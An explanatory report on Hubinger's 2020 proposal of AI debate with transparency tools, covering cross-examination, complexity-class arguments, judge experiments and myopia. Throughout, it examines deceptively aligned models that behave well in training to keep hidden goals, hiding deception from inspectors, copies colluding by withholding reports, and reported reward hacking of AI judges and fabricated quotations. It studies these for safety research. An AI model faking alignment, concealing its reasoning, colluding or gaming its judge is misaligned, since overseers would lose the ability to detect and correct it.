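# Debate with transparency tools: Hubinger's proposal for exposing deceptive AI debaters

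## What Hubinger proposed and the problem it addresses

AI safety via debate with transparency tools is a proposal for training advanced AI systems that do not deceive the people relying on them. Two copies of one model argue before a human judge, and training rewards the copy the judge favours. Each copy can also examine the other with transparency tools, which are methods for inspecting a neural network's internals to see what it is computing. A copy that finds signs of deception can win by showing them to the judge.

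The proposal comes from Evan Hubinger, who in 2020 was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares eleven ways of building such systems with existing machine learning methods, and debate with transparency tools is the ninth. Hubinger posted it on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers, on 29 May 2020, and a paper version followed in December. Many people had already written about individual approaches, but Hubinger complained that hardly anyone had compared them, and that most of the writing dealt with choosing a good training objective and neglected whether training would produce a model that pursues it.

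Hubinger judged every proposal by four criteria. Outer alignment is whether a model that pursued the training objective would behave as we want. Inner alignment is whether the model that training produces actually pursues that objective. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the method without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system could do the work people want from advanced AI. He included the last two because doing nothing is also safe, and he thought a proposal had to improve on that.

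In the forum version of *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger asked readers to treat each entry as "my version of that approach rather than any sort of canonical version". This matters for debate because other people invented it, so an objection to Hubinger's ninth proposal may not apply to their version. The entry is also short, with three numbered steps and a few pages of assessment, so many details remain open.

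### Debate as a training game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts from a limit on human feedback. People can train a model on tasks they know how to demonstrate, and also on tasks where they can only recognise success. For example, someone who cannot do a backflip can still tell whether a simulated robot has done one. But human feedback becomes unreliable when people cannot tell a good answer from a bad one even after reading it. A second model could point out flaws, but its criticism may also be wrong, so there must be a way to challenge that criticism, and then to challenge the challenge.

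The three researchers, all then at OpenAI, turned this regress into a zero-sum game between two agents. Both agents see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.

Irving and colleagues illustrated debate with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which is warmer, and the judge leans towards Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one side has no reply that would change the judge's mind. The judge sees a single line of argument, in which each side picked the reply most damaging to the other, rather than a full list of considerations about Alaska and Bali. They compared this to the board game Go,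 where a novice cannot evaluate a professional's move but can read the final score after two professionals have played the game out.

Debate rests on what Irving and his colleagues called their central claim, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They said that only experiments could settle whether this holds in a given setting. If it does, telling the truth convincingly is the best way to win, and a model trained hard enough to win should end up doing so. Training uses self-play, in which one network plays both sides and so always faces an opponent of its own strength. Researchers have since applied this method to language models, as in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Irving also worked with Buhl, Pfau and others on *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which lists the assumptions and further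 research that debate still needs.

### How a model can pass training with the wrong goal

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the distinction between outer and inner alignment. Hubinger explained it with a maze example in a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast, *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI*. Engineers train a model on small mazes and reward it for reaching the end, which is always marked by a green arrow. If that is all they want, the objective is outer aligned. If they also want the model to leave the walls standing but forget to reward that, they have an outer alignment failure.

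Inner alignment is a separate matter because the model never receives the reward as an input. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters, favours changes that raise the score, and in these mazes a model that heads for green arrows scores exactly as well as one that heads for the end. In a bigger maze with the arrow placed somewhere other than the end, the arrow-seeking model will skilfully navigate to the arrow, because both its abilities and its wrong goal carry over to the new setting.

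Moving the arrow around during training too, so that seeking it lowers the model's reward, may well correct a model that has simply latched on to arrows. It does not work on a model that knows it is in training and cares what happens afterwards. Hubinger and colleagues worked through the arithmetic on a small grid, and it carries over to the maze. Suppose there are five runs, two in training and three after it, and any wrong move in training leads gradient descent to replace the model's goal with the intended one. A model that goes for the arrow on the first run reaches only one arrow, because the correction follows at once, while a model that walks to the end in both training runs keeps its goal and then reaches three arrows. A model that aims to reach arrows in as many of the five runs as possible therefore does best by behaving perfectly for as long as anyone can still change it.

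In deceptive alignment, a model with goals other than the intended ones behaves well in training so that it can pursue those goals later. Hubinger and colleagues gave three conditions for this. The model's goal has to extend beyond the next parameter update, the model has to know roughly what training selects for, and it has to expect the threat of modification to end at some point. It doesn't need to be certain when training ends. Hubinger noted in a podcast that an unsure model could gamble by pursuing its own goal on some fraction of runs and doing the right thing on the rest.

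Hubinger told the Future of Life Institute that deception might even be the default outcome of much training. Part of his argument was that only one goal is exactly the intended one, while almost any goal, if the model holds it over a long enough period, gives the model a reason to behave as intended during training. He borrowed a colleague's analogy in which God selects people who follow the Bible. Only Jesus follows it because he wants what God wants, but any number of people could follow it as Blaise Pascal does, in order to get to heaven. The number of possible models of each kind doesn't settle which one gradient descent will reach, so Hubinger also argued that a model needs only small changes to become deceptive: a longer-term goal and some thinking about the training process. He called all of this speculation, fairly, since he was reasoning from theory without experimental evidence.

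If the central claim of debate holds and honest arguments win, a deceptively aligned Alice will argue honestly, because winning debates is how its real goal survives training. Bob will have no lie to refute, and the judge will be correct under the rules to reward Alice's sound argument. A perfect debate record would therefore look the same for an honest model and for one that is waiting for deployment.

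Irving and colleagues wrote that debate "is not designed as a solution to robustness issues", meaning failures that appear when a model leaves its training conditions. They also warned that the training process could be unsafe even if its end point were aligned, and expected that debate would need other methods alongside it. During training, the honest Alice and the deceptive one differ in the network's internals. The honest model has adopted the training objective as its goal, while the deceptive model treats that objective as a fact about the world, like the layout of the maze, and uses it to serve some other goal. A judge reading the transcript cannot see this difference, but someone able to read the network might.

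### Three steps and an example

Hubinger's procedure adds cross-examination and transparency tools to the basic game, in which a single model learns by self-play to win debates before a human judge. He calls the model's two copies Alice and Bob. In cross-examination, which he took from work by Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, each debater may question a copy of the other from an earlier point in the debate, and the judge sees the answer. The earlier copy cannot fit its answer to what has come up since. Each debater may also use transparency tools on the other's earlier copies, which this report calls inspection. A debater wins by producing evidence of what Hubinger calls "problematic cognition" in the other. He numbers the copies by move, so Alice₂ is Alice at its second move, and in his illustration Alice₂ inspects Bob₁.

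In an invented example, a town debates whether to dredge its river or raise its flood wall. Alice₁ argues that dredging would protect as many houses for a third of the money. Bob₁ defends the wall and objects that the river will silt up again within five years. Alice₂ answers that the quoted price already includes dredging every five years. This exchange could have happened under the 2018 rules, and a judge who knows nothing about silt cannot tell who is right.

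Bob₂ now cross-examines Alice₁, the copy from before anyone had mentioned silt, and asks how many dredgings the price covers. The copy answers that it covers one. The judge can compare this answer with what Alice₂ just claimed, and the contradiction defeats Alice's case.

Alice₃ has few arguments left about rivers, so it uses the transparency tools to inspect Bob₁. It finds a component that is active when a question looks like a training exercise and inactive when it looks like a real request. With the component switched off, Bob₁ stops recommending the wall and instead recommends giving an AI system sole control of the town's sluice gates. Alice₃ shows both results to the judge and wins the debate, although Bob was right about the silt.

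The parameter update after the verdict is what matters for safety. Alice and Bob share one set of weights, so the update makes the model more likely to inspect its opponents and less likely to perform the computation that exposed Bob. Because Alice is a copy of the same model, it very probably contains the same component, so its willingness to expose Bob is less obvious than the example suggests. If Bob₁ had not contained that component, the inspection would have found nothing, and Alice would have lost on the question of silt. Hubinger does not specify what should count as evidence or how a judge with no training in neural networks would check it.

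After training, the debates stop, and the user simply asks the first debater a question and takes its opening answer. The reasoning is that the first debater may defend any position, so it will pick the one most likely to win, and if honest and helpful positions win most often, its opening answer will be honest and helpful. Irving and colleagues had proposed the same shortcut, though they noted that the agents could still simulate debates to strengthen an answer. Skipping the debates saves a great deal of time, but it also means that nobody cross-examines or inspects the debater in ordinary use, so any protection the scheme offers has to be in the weights by the time training ends.

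### Why the debaters do the checking

Hubinger's first proposal is a simpler plan in which people inspect the model after training and before release. Chris Olah, a leading researcher on transparency tools, had described such a check as a "mulligan", or free second try, because developers can throw the model away and start over if something looks wrong. Hubinger thought this could plausibly catch a model that had picked up a stand-in goal like the green arrow. He doubted that it would catch a deceptive one, because the tools would have to work on a model "actively trying to trick them". He concluded that the checks probably had to be part of training to deal with deception, because they could then stop it from arising.

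Five of the eleven proposals do this through what Hubinger calls relaxed adversarial training, which trains a model to do its task and, at the same time, to lower the probability of catastrophe as estimated by an overseer. The overseer is a human who looks inside the model with the help of a model. Debate already includes an opponent with an incentive to find fault, and Hubinger gave that opponent the overseer's job. In the interview with the Future of Life Institute, he explained that a model wins if it can look inside its opponent and demonstrate a problem, and that developers can "then train away from those problems". The problem he named there was a lack of myopia, meaning that the opponent cares about more than the reward of the current debate. In the paper, he wrote more broadly of "deceptive or otherwise catastrophic behavior".

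A copy of the model has an advantage as an inspector because it is always exactly as capable as the model it examines, while human inspectors fall behind as models improve. But equal ability may not be enough. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues worried that whoever selects models by their internals might need to be better at finding problems than the models are at hiding them. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger allowed that a deceptive model might hide its deception even from a stronger overseer. Inspecting the model during training creates another problem, since a model that loses whenever an inspector catches it can improve either by deceiving less or by hiding its deception better. Hubinger raised this problem in the interview and left it unresolved. In the comments under the overview, he observed that all eleven proposals need at least some ability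 to interpret models if inner alignment is to work.

Irving and colleagues had proposed in 2018, before Hubinger's overview, that each debater receive the other's activations, the numbers passing through its network, from earlier steps of the debate. They mainly wanted to bring debaters closer to perfect play by letting them see each other's thoughts as well as the state of the debate. They added that shared activations would make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". They offered no tools for reading the activations and no reward for showing them to the judge. The lies they had in mind were false statements in the debate, which a deceptively aligned model need not make.

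Irving came much closer to Hubinger's third step in March 2019, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving*. He said that a debate agent might end up with goals of its own, so one would like to know why it says things as well as what it says. With good enough transparency tools, Bob could point to a malicious thought inside Alice and bring it into the debate. Without them, nobody could test Bob's accusations. Irving also warned that an advanced agent's thoughts would probably be advanced too, so describing them to a judge might require something as elaborate as debate. He considered this an unsolved problem. Hubinger later made this use of transparency tools the inner alignment half of a complete training plan.

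## The debate itself: whether honesty wins, what it can answer and what training costs

Hubinger added inspection to deal with debaters that have the wrong goal. But even a debater with the intended goal of winning debates will give good answers only if good answers win.

### Why the winning answer has to be the honest one

A fully trained Alice opens with the position most likely to win, so Hubinger's scheme is safe only if that position is honest and helpful. This is a demanding condition, because a single wrong answer can violate it. If the honest answer to a question would win 70% of debates and one wrong answer would win 75%, Alice gives that wrong answer every time, even if every other wrong answer would win less often than the honest one.

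Hubinger called it "a very open question" whether honesty wins in the limit of training, and thought the answer would depend on the questions, the judges and the length of the debates. He worried in particular that some positions are harder to defend whether or not they are true. A complicated argument gives an opponent more to attack, so a debater defending a true but complicated answer might lose to one defending a simple false answer.

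Hubinger was blunter in his interview with the Future of Life Institute, where he judged debate "at least more questionable" on outer alignment than imitative amplification, the rival method he worked on most. Imitative amplification trains a model to imitate a human who can consult copies of the model. Its ideal end point is a tree of people consulting each other, which is at least a concrete thing to study. For debate, one has to work out what a person would believe after hearing the best arguments on every side. People might converge on the truth, or some arguments might keep persuading them whatever anyone says in reply.

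A commenter on Hubinger's forum post graded all eleven proposals on whether they would deserve trust in unfamiliar domains, and gave debate with transparency tools a low mark. When asked about another proposal, the commenter expressed a low opinion of amplification and recursive methods because they produce whatever scores best under the selection process, which will be bad in the limit. The same worry applies to debate to the extent that judges make mistakes a debater can exploit.

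### Cross-examination

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes their attempts at OpenAI in late 2019 to make debate work between people. One person defended the right answer to a tricky physics question and another defended a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. Early free-form debates did not work reliably, even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

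The dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them or answered with questions of their own, and judges lost track of which objections still stood. The researchers then made each round focus on one disputed claim so that the verdict would depend on a small question, but this exposed a subtler trick.

One debate is about an iceberg that contains a large air bubble and floats in water. The dishonest debater argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and the water spills over. If the opponent disputes the increase in displacement, the dishonest debater says that "the iceberg" means the ice alone, which does displace more water. If the opponent disputes the spill, the dishonest debater says that "the iceberg" means the ice and air together. Neither meaning supports the whole argument, but this is hard to explain in 250 characters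 to a judge who is new to the physics.

With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask the copy that first made the claim what "the iceberg" means. It can repeat the question about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. If the answer is usually "ice alone", the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it is usually "ice and air", the honest debater points out that the air escapes and does not sink. If the answers contradict each other, it shows the judge the contradiction.

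Nobody can copy a human debater, so Barnes and colleagues devised substitutes, such as rewinding the debate when an answer surprises the other side. They found cross-examination promising in several practical examples, but this is far from showing that it met their 90% target. They also suspected that the game has no equilibrium, because each debater gains by being unpredictable to its opponent, a copy of itself, while staying consistent with its own earlier copies. If they were right, Hubinger's question about which strategy wins in the limit may have no settled answer.

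Another difficulty was that the instructions required judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest, so a single proven lie could decide the debate. This is harmless if honesty is the best strategy and both debaters have already learned it. But early in training both may be lying, and a judge who rewards only complete honesty gives them little reason to become slightly more honest.

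### Arguments too large for either side to check

Cross-examination helps a debater who knows where the flaw is. Barnes once played both sides of a debate about whether two pipes would squirt water equally far. A perpetual-motion argument persuaded her that they would, at least without friction. But she could also use the Bernoulli principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that they would not, and she could not find the mistake in that argument. Under the debate's rules, an argument counts as correct if the opponent cannot show a flaw.

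Barnes and colleagues used a counting example to show how a dishonest debater could exploit this. With illustrative numbers, suppose both debaters can count items exactly in small blocks but can only estimate larger ranges. The dishonest debater overstates the total across 1,024 blocks by eight. In each round it splits the range in two and spreads the excess over both halves. The honest debater cannot tell which half is wrong, so it challenges one at random. After ten rounds they reach a single block that both can count. If the excess sits in eight of the blocks, the chance that this block is one of them is less than 1%.

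A December 2020 follow-up post, *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem*, named the difficulty. Telling judges to reject any argument that nobody can check would not solve it, because many sound arguments are also too long to check. A dishonest debater could use that rule to dismiss them.

*Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) offers a partial answer. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each a probability and so does not have to identify the false one. If the prover disputes an estimate, the debate moves on to that smaller claim. The paper proves that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent if the argument is stable, roughly meaning that small errors in the estimates don't overturn the conclusion. The proof doesn't show how many of the questions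 people care about have stable arguments.

### How human judges do

Two experiments from October 2026 tested ordinary people as judges of AI debates. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for a true statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technical development and another copy argue for a false one. They recruited 507 people across five experiments and balanced the groups so that about half began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%). Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

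Debate therefore moved people towards the truth, though 57.6% is not far above the 50% they would get by guessing. Training can tolerate a lot of random error in verdicts, but predictable error is more dangerous because a debater can learn to cause it.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) looked for predictable errors in people's verdicts on 68 AI-written debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device: extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to anchor the judge. Each of 369 participants judged one debate. The devices shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). That side was as likely to be accusing an innocent suspect as the culprit. No device had a significant effect on its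 own.

Liu and colleagues told the debaters to use these devices and kept only debates in which a device swayed at least one AI judge. The experiment shows that people are vulnerable to such tricks, but not how often debaters would learn them in training.

Speaking order had a larger effect. Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when that debater spoke second. Since there were only two suspects, the first speaker won 59% of the time even when arguing for a falsehood. With only four stories, differences between the cases may explain part of this. Even so, Hubinger's Alice always speaks first, and a reward that barely differs between true and false openings would teach Alice little about honesty. Barnes and colleagues had worried about such an advantage and made both debaters move at the same time.

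### What debate could answer in principle

Hubinger's argument for performance competitiveness comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of the question. The 2018 debate paper modeled the judge as a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. With two perfect debaters, this judge can reach correct verdicts on every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

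Suppose two debaters disagree about the result of a computation with about a million steps. The dishonest debater has to state what the computer's memory contained halfway through. The honest debater picks the half with the error, and they repeat the process on that half. After twenty rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check.

This works only if the memory is small enough for the debaters to write down its contents. Otherwise, the dishonest debater can describe the halfway point vaguely enough to fit either half, as with the iceberg. Cross-examination fixes this by letting the honest debater ask an early copy of its opponent about any single bit. This raises debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, even if the solutions are exponentially long.

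In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger compared debate with two other proposals. Approval-based amplification trains a model to give answers that a person assisted by the model would approve of. Recursive reward modelling uses trained models to help people evaluate the next ones. He wrote that both could solve only problems in NP, those whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and suggested that debate might be significantly more capable.

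That advantage shrank within two months. In July 2020, Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* raised both rivals to PSPACE. Six days later, he raised them again, to EXP, in *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (HCH is the imagined tree of people consulting each other). His updated list also placed one form of imitative amplification above debate, the form in which people in the tree can pass each other pointers to texts of any length.

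| Class | Problems it contains | Methods that reach it, as of July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| P | Solvable in polynomial time | Imitating a human |
| PSPACE | Solvable with polynomial memory | Debate without cross-examination |
| EXP | Solvable in exponential time | Approval-based amplification, recursive reward modelling |
| NEXP | Solutions checkable in exponential time | Debate with cross-examination |
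| R | Solvable by some program that always finishes | Imitative amplification with pointers |

These are lower bounds, so any of the methods may be stronger. The December 2020 paper version of Hubinger's overview still gave the old comparison with NP.

Hubinger's claim that a method "accesses" a class is also weaker than it sounds. It assumes that the human can reliably solve every problem in P, that the models have unlimited strength, and that training reaches a perfect optimum. The method then accesses NEXP if the human has some strategy that makes the optimal model answer every NEXP problem correctly, even if the human can't verify the answers. If the claim is limited to problems whose answers the human can verify, debate without cross-examination accesses only NP instead of PSPACE.

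A commenter on the first July post objected that no physical machine could play these games optimally, because that would require solving problems far beyond P. The commenter argued that if the safety arguments concern optimal players, they establish nothing about the models anyone will build. One reply compared the proofs to a guarantee that a learning algorithm would succeed with unlimited data and computing power, which is some reason to trust the algorithm even though nobody has unlimited data. Another accepted that arguments about perfect play may not apply to real models, and concluded that researchers need guarantees that don't depend on perfect play. Hubinger described the proofs as "something like analogies".

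The objection weakens the safety argument more than the performance argument. A debater that falls short of NEXP may still be very useful. But real debaters, unlike the ones in the proofs, cannot find every flaw. This causes the obfuscated arguments problem, in which the dishonest side can win.

Hubinger also told the Future of Life Institute that a debate-trained model would only be able to solve language problems, and he asked whether answering questions would be enough in a very competitive market.

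### What training costs

Self-play has produced very strong players of Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft, which gave Hubinger a reason to expect debate to be fairly competitive as a training method. But a computer works out who won those games, while debate needs a person to read each transcript. This greatly reduces the amount of training data, and Hubinger thought getting data was probably the biggest problem.

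He suggested training a model to predict human verdicts and letting the debaters practise against it, but warned that this could create safety problems. One is that the debaters may learn to fool the model. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this danger at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the reward.

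A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model solved competition-style mathematics problems, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether its answers were right. In some runs the judge saw only the solution. In others the judge also saw a critique written by Bob, a second role played by the solver model. Bob's reward was the share of the judge's votes that Alice, the solver, failed to win. The researchers knew the correct answers but did not use them for training in either kind of run.

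Without Bob, the model learned to cheat by impersonating the judge or a critic. By 60% of the way through training, almost all of its solutions contained such commentary, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With Bob, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without, and remained stable as training continued. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The stability matters more than the two-point gain because, in a field with no answer key, nobody could tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

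This worked only if Bob was brief. With no word limit, he won on almost every problem by writing at length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left him less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will by default learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

Bob did not become honest either. Its standard prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions, but it was rewarded when Alice lost, and by late in training it rarely conceded and often quibbled over the wording of problems. Against a deliberately weakened judge, it made up quotations. Alice's answers still improved, which is what matters if users will only see Alice's opening answer.

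In another test, the researchers prompted Alice to give wrong answers, and training overrode the instruction. They called this a relatively mild test because a prompt is easier to override than a learned goal. Debate training also took longer to reach its peak, partly because only half of each batch was used to train Alice's solutions. In concurrent work that Kenton and colleagues discuss, Wells and colleagues used easier mathematics problems and found that accuracy rose while the critic increasingly exploited the judge.

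An AI judge must also be able to use the criticism it receives. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Adding a critic raised that score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three pairings but made no difference in the other two. In those two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge did less checking of its own when it had a critique. Rebuttals after the first critique added almost nothing, so shorter debates might save money, but the study tested only verdicts and trained no debaters.

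Carro and colleagues got similarly uneven results from AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. In most settings, debate did not help the AI judges as it had helped the human ones. Hubinger had suggested training a judge on human verdicts about debates. None of these teams did that, so his version of the shortcut could do better or worse.

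Hubinger left the transparency tools out of both competitiveness assessments. Developers would have to build tools that work on their most capable models, run those tools on earlier copies of the debaters throughout training, and pay judges to evaluate the results. For a different proposal that inspects the model at intervals, he did consider that training might never produce a model transparent enough to pass. Debate could have the same problem. The successes in Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft don't show how much work the tools would add, because no player in those games won by examining its opponent's network.

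## What an inspecting debater should look for, and why a copy might keep quiet

Hubinger's third step lets a debater win by exposing something bad inside its opponent, so judges need a rule for what counts as bad. That rule can't be a ban on deception, because Bob usually has to argue for a position he does not believe.

Alice speaks first and takes the position most likely to win, which leaves Bob with a weaker one. Suppose the model rates dredging the town's river above the flood wall. Alice argues for dredging and Bob for the wall. If Alice inspects Bob, she finds that his network represents dredging as the better plan even though he argues for the wall. Under a rule against deception, she could show this to the judge and win without answering any of his arguments. Hubinger listed this as his first difficulty with inner alignment. He did not know what condition would exclude deceptive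 alignment "while still allowing for the necessary deception of the second debater".

Because the copies share weights, punishing Bob's insincerity would also teach the model to stop arguing against its own beliefs, leaving the judge without a critic when those beliefs are wrong. Kenton and colleagues found that even a dishonest critic can help. So the rule has to let a debater argue insincerely to win the current debate, but forbid it to behave well now to get something later.

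### Caring only about the current debate

Hubinger's candidate rule is per-episode myopia, which means that a model cares only about its reward in the current episode, here a single debate. A myopic Bob will defend the wall insincerely, because that is his best chance of winning. But he will not give up reward in the current debate to preserve a hidden goal until deployment, because he doesn't care about deployment.

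Hubinger explained the reasoning to the Future of Life Institute when discussing amplification. Deceptive models are hard to recognise, so he suggested finding a larger set of models that contains all the deceptive ones and is easier to recognise. Training can then avoid the whole set, provided enough capable models remain outside it. Models that care about reward beyond the current episode form such a set. This set also includes harmless models with long-term goals, so avoiding it could exclude useful models if useful work requires such goals.

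An inspector can also find long-term goals earlier than lies. A model can care about the future before it works out that deceiving its trainers would help, and until then it has no reason to hide anything. By the time there are lies to find, the model may already be hiding things from the inspector.

A reader of the forum version asked whether an algorithm could test for myopia, or whether a person would have to judge it from a transparency tool's output. Hubinger guessed that myopia would be easier to verify than the absence of deception, but said "we still really just don't know". He thought the answer depended on better tools, a better understanding of the algorithms inside networks and better definitions of myopia.

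### Telling where a plan ends

Hubinger's next proposal, *AI safety via market making* (2020), explains that the rule may be hard to enforce because good debaters plan ahead. Alice might leave a gap in her opening because she has a strong reply ready if Bob attacks it. An inspector will find planning in any competent debater, so it must work out whether the plan stops at the verdict or continues past it.

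Market making relaxes this requirement. One model, the predictor, forecasts what a person will conclude about a question. Another, the adversary, writes something meant to move the person's view as far as possible from the forecast. The predictor uses this text to update its forecast, and the two models repeat the process until the forecast stops changing. Developers then discard the adversary and give users the predictor.

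Training rewards the adversary at each step for the shift it causes then. An adversary that planned ahead could collect more reward by releasing its information in tiny pieces, so the scheme requires per-step myopia, which means optimizing only for the effect of the current statement. Hubinger thought this considerably easier to check, because an inspector only has to detect whether the model plans across steps at all.

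Market making also doesn't force anyone to defend the weaker side. The adversary may still have an incentive to mislead when the forecast is already right, but a rule against lying would do no harm here, because an adversary with nothing true left to add would leave the forecast unchanged and the procedure would end. Hubinger lets each new adversary inspect the previous one and earn reward by exposing its lies. This doesn't protect against a deceptive predictor, which is the model people will use, so he added a separate check on it. Developers then have to align two models instead of one.

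### What myopia might fail to rule out

In *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021), Mark Xu and Hubinger looked for gaps in the idea of myopia itself. They distinguished myopic training, which rewards only short-term success, from myopic thinking, which such training may fail to produce. They also argued that a model can think myopically and still act as if it cared about the future.

In their toy example, an agent can press a button to gain one point now, but pressing takes ten points from the agent in the next episode. Refraining resembles deceptive alignment because it gives up reward now for reward later. A myopic agent should press, unless the agents in successive episodes reason alike and know it. In that case, an agent that presses can infer that its predecessor also pressed, so it gets 1 − 10 = −9 points. An agent that refrains can infer that its predecessor refrained too, so it gets 0.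 The myopic agent therefore refrains, purely for its own benefit in the current episode.

An agent may also hold back because it is unsure where it is. In another version, pressing takes ten points from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that thinks it has more than a 10% chance of being one of those later agents won't press, because it expects to lose more than the one point it would gain. A debater that can't tell whether it is in training or deployment might reason similarly. Xu and Hubinger suggested building agents with a deliberately "dumb" decision theory, so that they would always betray copies of themselves and never doubt where they are. One commenter expected this to be about as hard as aligning the agents.

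In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), Alex Mallen argued that a model which optimises each single action might be less likely to try to take over than one which optimises reward over a whole episode, while being just as useful in typical cases. This resembles Hubinger's preference for per-step myopia. But in Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), Mallen warned that such models could still acquire ambitious goals in deployment, for instance because seeking reward no longer makes sense there and the model starts to reflect on what to do instead. This is a particular concern for Hubinger's scheme because a model trained to care only about winning debates will have no debates to win when it answers questions in deployment.

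### When the opponent is a copy

Even with a good definition of myopia, Hubinger's proposal relies on Alice to report any violation by Bob, and Alice is a copy of Bob. If she shares his hidden long-term goal, exposing him wins her the debate but puts her own goal at risk.

As a made-up example, suppose Alice wins half her debates on argument alone and always wins when she exposes Bob. Exposing him then gains her half a win on average. A myopic Alice considers only that gain, so she exposes him. Now suppose Alice has a goal for after deployment that she values as much as 1,000 wins, and that exposing Bob carries a 1% chance of training that goal away. On average, she would lose the equivalent of ten wins to gain half of one, so she keeps quiet.

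Alice has the least incentive to report deception when her opponent is deceptive, because the two are copies of the same model and she would share her opponent's long-term goal. If she is myopic, she is willing to report, but her opponent is myopic too, so there is nothing to find. But the copies may not match perfectly, since they play different roles and a half-formed goal might influence one role more than the other. Inspection is therefore most likely to work early, before a long-term goal governs everything the model does.

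A commenter under Hubinger's overview raised a similar problem for amplification, where a person uses an earlier version of a model to check the current one. If the current version realises that its goals differ from the person's and decides to hide this, the earlier version may realise the same thing during the check and make the same decision. Hubinger agreed that this would be a problem and replied that the check would have to catch models that were going to become deceptive before they realised it, perhaps by verifying myopia. That answer is circular in debate, because the verifier is a copy whose myopia is in doubt.

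Vojtech Kovarik argued in *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* (2020) that debate depends on fully opposed rewards. He imagined a debater who notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out raises the debater's chance of winning by 5% but has a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater speaks up if a confused judge declares a draw, but keeps quiet if confusion means both sides lose. The rewards in Hubinger's proposal are fully opposed, but two deceptive copies also share an interest in keeping their weights unchanged, so their actual game is no longer zero-sum.

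Kovarik assumed in his argument that each debater's only final goal is to win. In the comments, he wrote that developers must ensure this separately, and that anyone who relies on the other debater to ensure it has "already made a mistake". Hubinger's inspection step relies on the other debater for this.

Copies do prevent one kind of collusion. A commenter on Kovarik's post imagined a judge who presses a button if Alice wins and leaves it alone if Bob wins. Training might teach Alice to want the button pressed and Bob to want no current in the wire. They could then persuade the judge to cut the wire and press the button, which each would count as a win. Kovarik replied that using copies would eliminate most such cases, because debaters with the same beliefs and the same idea of winning have less to trade.

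Eric Drexler makes the best-known case that developers can prevent collusion. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he lists conditions that help AI systems collude, including small numbers, similar histories and goals, free communication, and repeated decisions that others can observe. Two copies that debate repeatedly meet most of these conditions, but a single defector can ruin their collusion, which Drexler thinks makes debate disruptive to it. His main remedy is to use many different systems with opposing roles, so his argument supports inspection by a differently trained model better than inspection by a copy. Replacing the copy with such a model would remove the guarantee in Hubinger's scheme that the inspector is as capable as the model it inspects.

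The opposing view is that no such arrangement will hold against sufficiently capable systems. If they can predict each other's reasoning, each can cooperate on the condition that the others will. People can't join the bargain because they can't make or offer such predictions. Diversity among the systems makes those predictions harder, which gives Drexler's design some chance. Copies hardly need to predict anything, since each can expect the other to reach the same conclusion it does.

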